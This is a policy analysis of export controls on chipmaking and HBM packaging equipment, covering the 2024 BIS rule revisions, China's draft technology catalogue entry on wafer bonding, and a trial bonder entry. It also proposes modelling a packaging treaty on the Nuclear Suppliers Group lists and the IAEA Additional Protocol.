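In December 2024 BIS corrected several limits it had set for deposition and epitaxy equipment in 2023. It deleted one deposition paragraph, 3B001.d.11, which had been on the list for more than a year. BIS explained that the paragraph's parameters did not cover the machines it meant to control. The error probably did little harm, because three other paragraphs covered those machines.

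Two other deposition paragraphs had applied only to machines that kept wafers in an inert gas or a high vacuum while moving them between steps. The vacuum limit was 0.01 pascals, about a ten-millionth of atmospheric pressure. BIS dropped this condition because transfer pressure "may vary from system to system". A machine that moved wafers at 0.02 pascals could have deposited the same metal but not been covered by the entry.

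BIS removed a similar condition on the atmosphere in the chamber from the paragraph on epitaxy. It wanted to cover every system with similar performance, whatever its architecture. It did not intend to change the entry's scope, but it asked companies whether the new wording covered more or fewer machines. It also converted the temperature limit from 685°C to 958 kelvin, although 685°C is 958.15 kelvin. A chamber designed for exactly 685°C therefore met the old limit but is 0.15 kelvin too hot for the new one, though this is unlikely to matter in practice.

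The vacuum and atmosphere conditions described how a machine worked internally, and toolmakers can often get the same result another way. A limit on the result, such as film thickness or hole depth, is harder to design around, but it can also be harder to check because the result depends on the settings and materials the plant uses.

BIS kept its 300-millisecond limit on gas switching in etchers but added a looser 500-millisecond limit in 3B993. An etcher with 310-millisecond valves could therefore move from the weak anti-terrorism tier into 3B993 if it met the other conditions.

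The stricter entry covers an etcher only if it meets all of those other conditions too. One is that the wafer holder has at least 20 temperature elements, so a machine with 250-millisecond valves and 19 elements also falls into the looser entry. Each condition added to an entry exempts some harmless machines, but it also gives designers another way to avoid that entry.

BIS had used a similar second band, 3A090.b, for AI chips in 2023. Rhodium Group, a research firm, described it as a grey zone for chips just below the main thresholds. A second band gives manufacturers less reason to rate a product slightly under the main limit, although the band has its own lower edge.

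Clerical errors can also change an entry's meaning. In the paragraph on imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into a coating on the wafer, BIS printed the alignment accuracy limit as "1.5" with no unit, though its explanation of the rule gives nanometres. An exporter who assumed microns would apply a limit a thousand times looser.

The DRAM tests in the same rule needed correcting within weeks. They replaced BIS's half-pitch test, which was still in use elsewhere ten months later. China Policy's *Beijing tightens rare earth exports tied to semiconductors* reports that a Chinese notice of 9 October 2025 applied to rare earths for making DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less.

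### Exclusive tools and shared ones

The December 2024 rule also separated equipment by how chipmakers use it. BIS kept the country-wide controls in ECCN 3B001 for tools specific to advanced-node chips and created 3B993 and 3B994 for tools that older plants also use. 3B994 includes certain ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into the silicon.

3B994 is the less restrictive of the two new entries. A Korean company shipping from South Korea to a Footnote 5 entity may need a US licence for a 3B993 tool but not for a 3B994 tool.

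BIS moved seven kinds of equipment from 3B001 to 3B993, including annealing tools, cleaning tools and some less advanced lithography machines. It called them "node-agnostic", meaning that chipmakers use them for both old and new generations of chips. In one case it used parameters to split a type of deposition tool between the two entries. Machines that deposit a particular insulating film stayed in 3B001 if they could work in openings narrower than 35 nanometres and less than 45 nanometres apart, among other conditions. A looser version of the entry went into 3B993.

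Exclusive use depends on the market, so it can change while the machine stays the same. BIS moved the seven kinds of equipment just over a year after describing most of its 2023 additions as exclusive to advanced logic chips. Older plants may have started using some of them in the meantime, or BIS may have learned more about existing uses. An entry based on exclusive use therefore needs regular market research to stay accurate.

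Thermocompression bonders would almost certainly count as node-agnostic. If BIS wanted to control them on the same principles, 3B993 or 3B994 would be a more natural fit than 3B001.

### China's draft entry on wafer bonding

China's draft rule on memory technology is closer to a pure process entry, because it would control the knowledge needed to carry out a process, not the machines. It would amend a long-standing catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that China added battery-manufacturing technologies in July 2025, which CSET took as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

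On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export controls and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that these would include restrictions on design technology for 3D flash memory and for AI chips that combine several dies. According to Downing, the memory entry appears under AI chip design and also covers DRAM.

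YMTC uses wafer bonding to make its flash memory. 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026) explains that YMTC makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then joins the wafers by hybrid bonding. YMTC calls this Xtacking, while Kioxia and Sandisk call their version CBA. A definition that refers to wafer bonding covers the technique whatever a company calls it, however many memory layers the chip has, and whichever brand of bonder is used.

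The draft also contains parameters. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026) reports that a design would need a licence if it used wafer bonding, had a data speed of at least 1.5 gigabits per second, or stored at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. The article misdates the draft to 2024, so its other details may also be unreliable.

The word "or" affects how much DRAM the three tests cover. If the tests are alternatives and apply to DRAM, the speed test would cover nearly all modern designs, since DDR5 runs at about 6 gigabits per second per connection and even HBM2 runs at 2.4. The reference to bonding would then add little. If a design had to meet all three tests, most DRAM would not be covered. CXMT's G4 die, for example, stores only 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre.

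"Wafer bonding" is also too narrow a term for how HBM is made. A treaty entry that copied the Chinese wording would not cover today's thermocompression lines, which join separate dies.

Customs officers would have little to inspect under the Chinese rule. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in an interview published by Xinhua that the rule would not cover products made with the listed technologies. Covered exports include selling a patent, licensing a technology for use abroad, and putting a technology's owner under foreign control. The ministry already requires companies to register such exports in advance, giving the parties, destination, intended use and expected value, but in this interim period they don't yet need permission. Once the rule is final, provincial authorities would have 30 working days to review a licence application, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

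China's draft covers some equipment for making solar cells. Xinhua reports that a few listed machines would need a licence if they carried technology that met the technical limits. The spokesperson noted that solar technology often leaves the country when a company exports, installs, adjusts or upgrades a production line. The same is probably true of bonders, since a supplier usually has to set up the machine and help the customer find the right settings. The notice does not treat equipment in the AI category this way, so a Chinese-made hybrid bonder seems to remain outside the draft.

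### A trial entry for thermocompression bonders

Published specifications allow a rough test of how a parameter entry for bonders might work. Suppose a treaty covered machines that join dies with heat and pressure and have all of the following:

- a placement accuracy of 2 microns or finer, at three standard deviations
- a maximum bond force of at least 200 newtons
- a heating rate of at least 150°C per second
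- a design suited to stacks of eight or more dies

The limits come from two products. ASMPT advertises its FIREBIRD bonder as accurate to 2.0 microns and proven for 16-layer HBM stacks. Besi rates its bonder at an accuracy of 2 microns, a force of 250 newtons and a heating rate of 200°C per second. The HBM bonder in this test combines the FIREBIRD's accuracy and stack height with the force and heating rate of Besi's bonder.

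*NanoFab Tool*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes an ordinary laboratory flip-chip bonder that positions dies to within 1 micron but presses with at most 400 grams of force, or about 4 newtons. ASMPT's *AFC Plus* describes a photonics bonder with an accuracy of 1 micron, high force and temperatures above 350°C. The University of Leeds' *Packaging and bonding* describes a university die bonder that aligns to within 0.5 microns and applies up to 400 newtons.

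| Machine | Accuracy test alone | Accuracy and force | All four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bonder | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| NIST flip-chip bonder | False alarm | Outside | Outside |
| Photonics bonder | False alarm | False alarm if its force reaches 200 newtons | Probably outside |
| Leeds die bonder | False alarm | False alarm | Probably outside |

Accuracy is a poor test on its own because the three other machines are all more accurate than the HBM bonder. Laboratories and photonics companies can probably spend longer positioning each die. The force test excludes the NIST machine but not the one at Leeds. Many flip-chip bonders in mass production would fail the heating test because they only place the dies, and the solder is melted later in an oven, as SemiAnalysis describes.

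The stack-height test does the most to exclude the photonics and university machines, but it is a test of purpose. The entry says "designed for" stacking eight dies, so whether a machine is covered depends on how its maker describes it. If the entry said "capable of", it would cover many machines that nobody uses for memory, because a 16-layer HBM4 stack is less than 0.8 millimetres tall and most bonders can probably lift a die that high.

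Some false alarms may also involve machines that add real capacity. ASMPT notes that work with the AFC Plus can often count as thermocompression bonding, and that some customers need its capabilities for through-silicon vias. Such machines might affect a country's HBM output in large numbers, though a few would make little difference.

### Misses, ratings and upgrades

The trial entry would miss the placement machines and ovens used in SK hynix's main method, as well as hybrid bonders that join dies without heat. An entry defined by process could cover all three methods if it applied to any equipment used to stack DRAM dies, but inspectors would then have to find out what each plant was stacking.

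A slow thermocompression bonder could escape as well. Besi gives a maximum output of 1,000 dies an hour from two bonding heads, or 7.2 seconds per die for each head. If each die has to warm by 200°C, heating takes one second at Besi's rate and ten seconds at 20°C per second. The slower machine would need 16.2 seconds per die:

output = 2 × 3,600 ÷ 16.2 = 444 dies an hour

A slow bonder could still make HBM, but a plant would need 2.25 times as many machines, so a line that needed 16 fast bonders would need 36 slow ones. None of the slow bonders would appear in the register.

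The wording of the accuracy limit matters even more, because ASMPT and Besi both advertise an accuracy of 2 microns, and an entry for machines "finer than 2 microns" would miss both. The entry also has to state how many standard deviations the limit refers to. If placement errors follow a normal distribution, three standard deviations cover about 99.7 percent of placements and one covers about 68 percent. A machine accurate to 2 microns at one standard deviation is accurate to only 6 microns at three.

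A maker could also change its published rating from 2.0 to 2.1 microns without changing the machine. HBM's joints are tens of microns apart, so the extra tenth of a micron would make little difference to a buyer. Inspectors could guard against this by measuring performance themselves, or the treaty could require owners to declare every bonder accurate to 5 microns and reserve closer checks for those accurate to 2. The wider band would include many more ordinary machines. Even the narrow band includes general-purpose equipment, such as Finetech's *FINEPLACER femto pro* (2025), which also reaches 2 microns and can join parts with adhesive, solder or ultrasound.

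Software can also take a machine past the limit after delivery. Suppose a maker ships a bonder whose software restricts heating to 140°C per second, then sells the owner a key that raises the limit to 200°C per second. The machine now meets the heating test, but the upgrade did not pass through customs. BIS acknowledged in December 2024 that keys for dormant functions can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one. It kept its existing policies on such keys, which vary by category of item.

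Owners can also change the hardware. Finetech's *Advanced Sub-Micron Bonder* (2022) advertises a modular machine that customers can refit throughout its service life. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD Series* describes a bonder that buyers can reconfigure on site for strips, separate substrates or whole wafers. A treaty could address both problems by judging a bonder by the best performance its maker offers for that model and requiring owners to report upgrades.

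The limits would need revision as memory changes. ASMPT expects the joints between dies to get closer together from HBM3E to HBM4 and HBM5, which will require more accurate bonders. A limit of "2 microns or finer" would still cover those bonders, but ordinary bonders will probably improve too, so it would cover more of them each year.

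## Nuclear supplier lists as a model for a treaty's packaging items

Nuclear exporters had to deal with machines that have both harmless and dangerous uses long before HBM existed. They keep two lists, one that classifies items mainly by purpose and another that classifies them by performance. A packaging treaty could borrow that division, as well as elements of the declarations that many countries make to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

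### A list by purpose and a list by performance

The lists belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 48 member governments coordinate their nuclear export controls. The members include Russia and China, according to an IAEA circular.

The approach goes back to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. Under the treaty, equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make or process certain nuclear materials can go to a country without nuclear weapons only if those materials are under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. The treaty did not define the quoted phrase, so 15 governments met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on its meaning, according to a United Nations paper. Their meetings led to the Zangger Committee, which interprets the phrase through a list of items. *Export controls* (2026), a briefing-book chapter, reprints the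 committee's statement that its understandings have no status in international law and that its list has grown considerably as technology has changed.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device, and published its own trigger list in 1978. The current version is in Part 1 of the group's guidelines, *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). Its entry for rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders in uranium centrifuges, begins "Especially designed or prepared thin-walled cylinders with thickness of 12 mm or less". The entry covers only tubes that are also 75 to 650 millimetres in diameter and made of a material that is strong for its weight. Like the US entry for via etchers, it defines the item by both its purpose and its measurements.

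The trigger list is an export control that makes most sales depend on the buyer's country accepting inspection. A supplier should send a listed item to a country without nuclear weapons only if that country has accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, including material that will not be used with the item. For enrichment equipment such as rotor tubes, the supplier should apply further tests.

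Part 2, the dual-use list, covers goods that ordinary industry also needs. One example is the frequency changer, which controls the speed of an electric motor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) covers any device that can drive a motor and has "Multiphase output providing a power of 40 VA or greater", operation at 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2 percent, whatever its maker designed it for. The exporting government weighs the risk of diversion and should obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use the item and an assurance that it will not be used for nuclear weapons.

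The trigger list also covers frequency changers especially designed for centrifuge motors, with the same limits of 600 hertz and 0.2 percent. A seller who disputes that purpose may avoid the trigger list's controls, but the dual-use list usually still applies.

Manufacturers have adapted to the limits. Beckhoff's *Dual Use*, a page from a German maker of industrial drives, says EU export controls cover frequency converters at 600 hertz and above but not those at 599 hertz or below. The NSG anticipated one way around the limit and also listed software that raises a converter's performance to the controlled level. A packaging treaty would need a similar entry for software keys that speed up a bonder after delivery.

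The dual-use list also specifies how to test some machines. To measure a machine tool's positioning accuracy, the tester must keep the tool and the measuring equipment at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it. The measuring equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the tool. By that standard, checking a bonder with a 2-micron accuracy limit would require an instrument accurate to 0.5 microns.

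### How the lists change

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) makes decisions by consensus, and any change to its Part 1 guidelines needs unanimous consent. It publishes agreed changes to the lists after each annual meeting and sends a consolidated version to the IAEA every three years, most recently in April 2026 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The guidelines are not legally binding, so a change takes effect only through national law, and each government decides which of those publications to act on.

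Changes agreed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) can take years to enter national rules. According to *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, a single US rule adopted changes that the NSG had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022, so the US took at least three years to adopt the older ones.

The NSG still agreed on technical changes in 2023, 2024 and 2025, even though it decides by consensus and its members include Russia and Russia's Western opponents. The 2025 change adjusted the temperature range for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it. Agreement on an entry for HBM bonders would probably be harder because it would involve much larger commercial interests.

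### Declaring factories and exports

The supplier lists apply when goods cross a border. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, also covers what a country makes for itself. Its first annex lists 15 activities, including making rotor tubes, assembling centrifuges and producing nuclear-grade graphite. The country must describe the scale of operations at each location where these take place. Its first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, and updates are due by 15 May each year.

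States also report exports of equipment listed in a second annex. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, they give the identity and quantity of the items, the export date and the intended location in the receiving country. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm these details, and that state then has 60 days to do so. If one state reported sending 40 items and the other confirmed receiving 37, the agency could ask about the other three. Nobody can make this comparison for bonders using today's customs data.

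The IAEA does not check every declaration. It can ask to visit a declared factory to resolve a question or inconsistency, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, and can examine production and shipping records there. The state may ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets by limiting what inspectors see. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

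The protocol's export reports cover the kinds of equipment on the trigger list but not those on the dual-use list. A state therefore reports exports of rotor tubes, but not of the filament-winding machines that can make them. Bonders and grinders similarly make a sensitive component, HBM stacks, so a treaty that copied the protocol too closely could require reports on exports of the stacks but not of the equipment used to make them.

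In the United States, companies report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which compiles the national declaration, according to its *Draft Handbook for Sites*. *Draft Handbook for Locations* includes one form for exports of listed equipment and another for confirming imports. In an example from a later BIS handbook, a site with a building that makes zirconium tubes has to file two general forms, one for the building and one for the activity. BIS, which also decides whether a bonder needs a licence, therefore already has a procedure for passing company declarations to an international inspectorate.

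### What AI-agreement proposals cover

Proposals for international AI agreements concentrate on finished chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, seven from 2025 and one from 2024. Six would track chip production, three would inspect chip factories, and two would control exports of chipmaking equipment. None of the comparison's policy categories is specific to HBM or packaging tools, although some broader ones could include them.

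*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would put inspectors at declared computing sites to verify how the chips there are used. Under the draft, the parties might restrict the memory bandwidth of working chips to help separate permitted from prohibited uses. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that the draft would also track and cap chip production.

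*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) catalogues possible measures. One is a chain of custody, in which companies document each transfer and storage of components along the AI chip supply chain. Another is a shared export control on AI chips and "major components", with licences from an international authority. Either measure would fit an HBM stack but not a bonder, which is not part of the chip.

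Koopmanschap and Barten consider packaging a good place to monitor production because so few companies package AI chips or make HBM. They would track each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. They think this would be enough for now if production also stopped at any plant that inspectors could not track, since a secret factory could not make frontier chips. If dangerous AI came to need less computing power, smaller and simpler factories might be able to make the chips for it, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well.

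They do not specify which equipment. A secret stacking line would be much easier to hide than a chip factory, but it would still need a supply of DRAM dies with vias. A register of bonders would therefore be most useful as a check on the declared output of DRAM plants.

The study also shows why a register should start early. It cites Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch could attribute 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the rest to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Bonders already in use would pose a similar problem, although there are far fewer of them and their makers should know where most went.

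### A two-tier list for packaging

The trigger tier of a packaging list could contain HBM stacks and the bonders designed to stack them. By analogy with nuclear safeguards, members would send these items only to countries that let inspectors count all their HBM, including stacks made domestically. The dual-use tier could contain general-purpose bonders that meet a performance limit, and grinders for very thin wafers. Makers of phones and image sensors could keep buying those machines if they stated where and how they would use them.

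The treaty could treat bonders the way the nuclear supplier lists treat frequency changers, setting the same performance limits in both tiers and assigning each machine to a tier by its purpose. A toolmaker that said its bonder was for many kinds of chip might avoid the stricter conditions but would still have to report the machine.

| Item | Tier | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
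| HBM stacks | Trigger | Memory makers and packaging sites | Numbers made, shipped, mounted, scrapped and in stock, by generation |
| Bonders built for HBM | Trigger | Toolmakers and the plants that use the machines | Model, serial number, address, delivery and installation dates, upgrades and service visits |
| Other bonders within the performance limits | Dual-use | Toolmakers | Yearly deliveries by model and country, with serial numbers kept on file |
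| Grinders for very thin wafers | Dual-use | Toolmakers | Yearly deliveries by model and country, with serial numbers kept on file |

Companies would report to their own government, which would pass the figures to the inspectors. The Additional Protocol does not expressly require serial numbers, so a packaging treaty would have to add this. The NSG's dual-use list covers second-hand goods on the same terms as new ones, which would be a sensible rule for bonders too.

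Service records would help show whether a machine was running. If a plant declared ten bonders out of use while the toolmaker was replacing worn parts on eight of them, an inspector would have a good reason to visit. The records would be less useful for plants that did their own repairs or took parts from other machines.

The protocol's reporting intervals are too long for packaging items. An item exported on 1 January need not be reported until 30 May. If the IAEA asked for confirmation that day, the importing state would have until 29 July to reply, almost seven months after the shipment. If the machines started work at once, a buyer could make nearly 700,000 good stacks in that time, based on the 100,000 a month calculated earlier for a 16-bonder line with poor yields. Notice before shipment would be safer. BIS already requires 45 days' notice under its licence exception for certain older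 chip plants.

Another NSG rule could cover HBM that is already mounted in a package. Under this rule, governments should restrict exports of an uncontrolled product that contains a controlled component if the component is the product's principal element and can feasibly be removed. They judge whether it is the principal element partly by quantity, value and technical know-how. The rule would apply to the non-functional chips with HBM attached that Samsung's distributors allegedly sold to China, since the memory was the only valuable part, but not to a working accelerator.

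### Differences between centrifuges and bonders

A uranium centrifuge is easier to recognise than an HBM bonder. The trigger list describes a rotating baffle inside the rotor and at least three separate gas channels, which other centrifuges do not have. A bonder for HBM may look much like one for processors. Some trigger-list equipment also has peaceful uses outside the nuclear industry, so the difference is one of degree. The NSG applies its centrifuge controls even to plants that separate isotopes of other elements, for example for medicine, but there are few such plants, and much of the electronics industry uses bonders.

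Order size is also a weaker clue to the buyer's purpose for packaging equipment than for centrifuge parts. The NSG notes that an enrichment plant needs so many centrifuge parts that a large order can indicate what the buyer is doing. Such a plant has many thousands of centrifuges, while 16 bonders could equip a useful HBM line, and an order of that size would look the same as one from an ordinary packaging contractor.

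Memory also changes faster than centrifuges do. HBM4 followed HBM3E into production in less than three years, so a three-year publication cycle could last longer than a generation of memory. The Additional Protocol has a quicker procedure, which lets the IAEA's Board amend the annexes on the advice of experts. Amendments take effect four months later, but the procedure helps only if the Board uses it. The annex published in 1997 describes centrifuge cylinders 75 to 400 millimetres across, while the NSG's 2023 trigger list goes up to 650, so a 500-millimetre rotor tube would be on the list but outside the annex as first published.

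### China as a party and a maker

Under the nuclear system's model protocol, countries without nuclear weapons accept every measure, while nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, choose which to accept. A packaging treaty could not work that way, because the two countries whose hardware mattered most would decide for themselves what to declare.

For China, manufacturing declarations would matter more than export reports. A bonder that a Chinese toolmaker sold to CXMT would not cross a border, so a supplier list would not cover it. The Additional Protocol's approach would at least identify the toolmaker's factory, but inspectors could not determine from a general description of its "scale of operations" how many bonders it had delivered.

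China would also want something in return. Under the nuclear trigger list, countries that accept inspection can generally get access to technology, whereas BIS applies a presumption of denial to HBM sales to Chinese companies, inspected or not. If that policy continued under a treaty, China would disclose its HBM capacity without gaining the right to buy HBM. Washington could offer to license sales to inspected Chinese sites, but China would then get some of the HBM that US export controls are meant to deny it. A treaty that limited both countries' AI hardware might give China enough reason to join without such sales, depending on its other terms.

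Countries outside the NSG have raised a related objection, that suppliers imposed requirements on them without their participation. The group acknowledges this concern in its own history (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic*, 2026). China would have the same complaint about a packaging list that the United States and its allies drafted before inviting it to join.

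### Slow updates and evasion

The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. According to the IAEA's document, evidence then emerged that a member of the NPT had used unlisted dual-use goods it had bought to build listed items. The document does not name the country, which was Iraq. The NSG adopted the dual-use list in 1992, 14 years after the trigger list. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. A thorough review of both lists from 2010 to 2013 produced 54 amendments.

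The NSG has also made exceptions for political reasons. In 2008 it allowed nuclear trade with India's inspected civilian facilities, even though India had nuclear weapons and had not accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Members of a packaging treaty might face similar pressure to excuse an important chipmaking country from a full count.

A Chinese company that had to declare any HBM bonder it bought might follow Iraq's example and assemble one from unlisted motors, heaters and positioning stages. Listing all those parts would affect many ordinary machines. The NSG has not solved this problem, and its 2023 guidelines still commit governments to "seek a workable definition for component parts".
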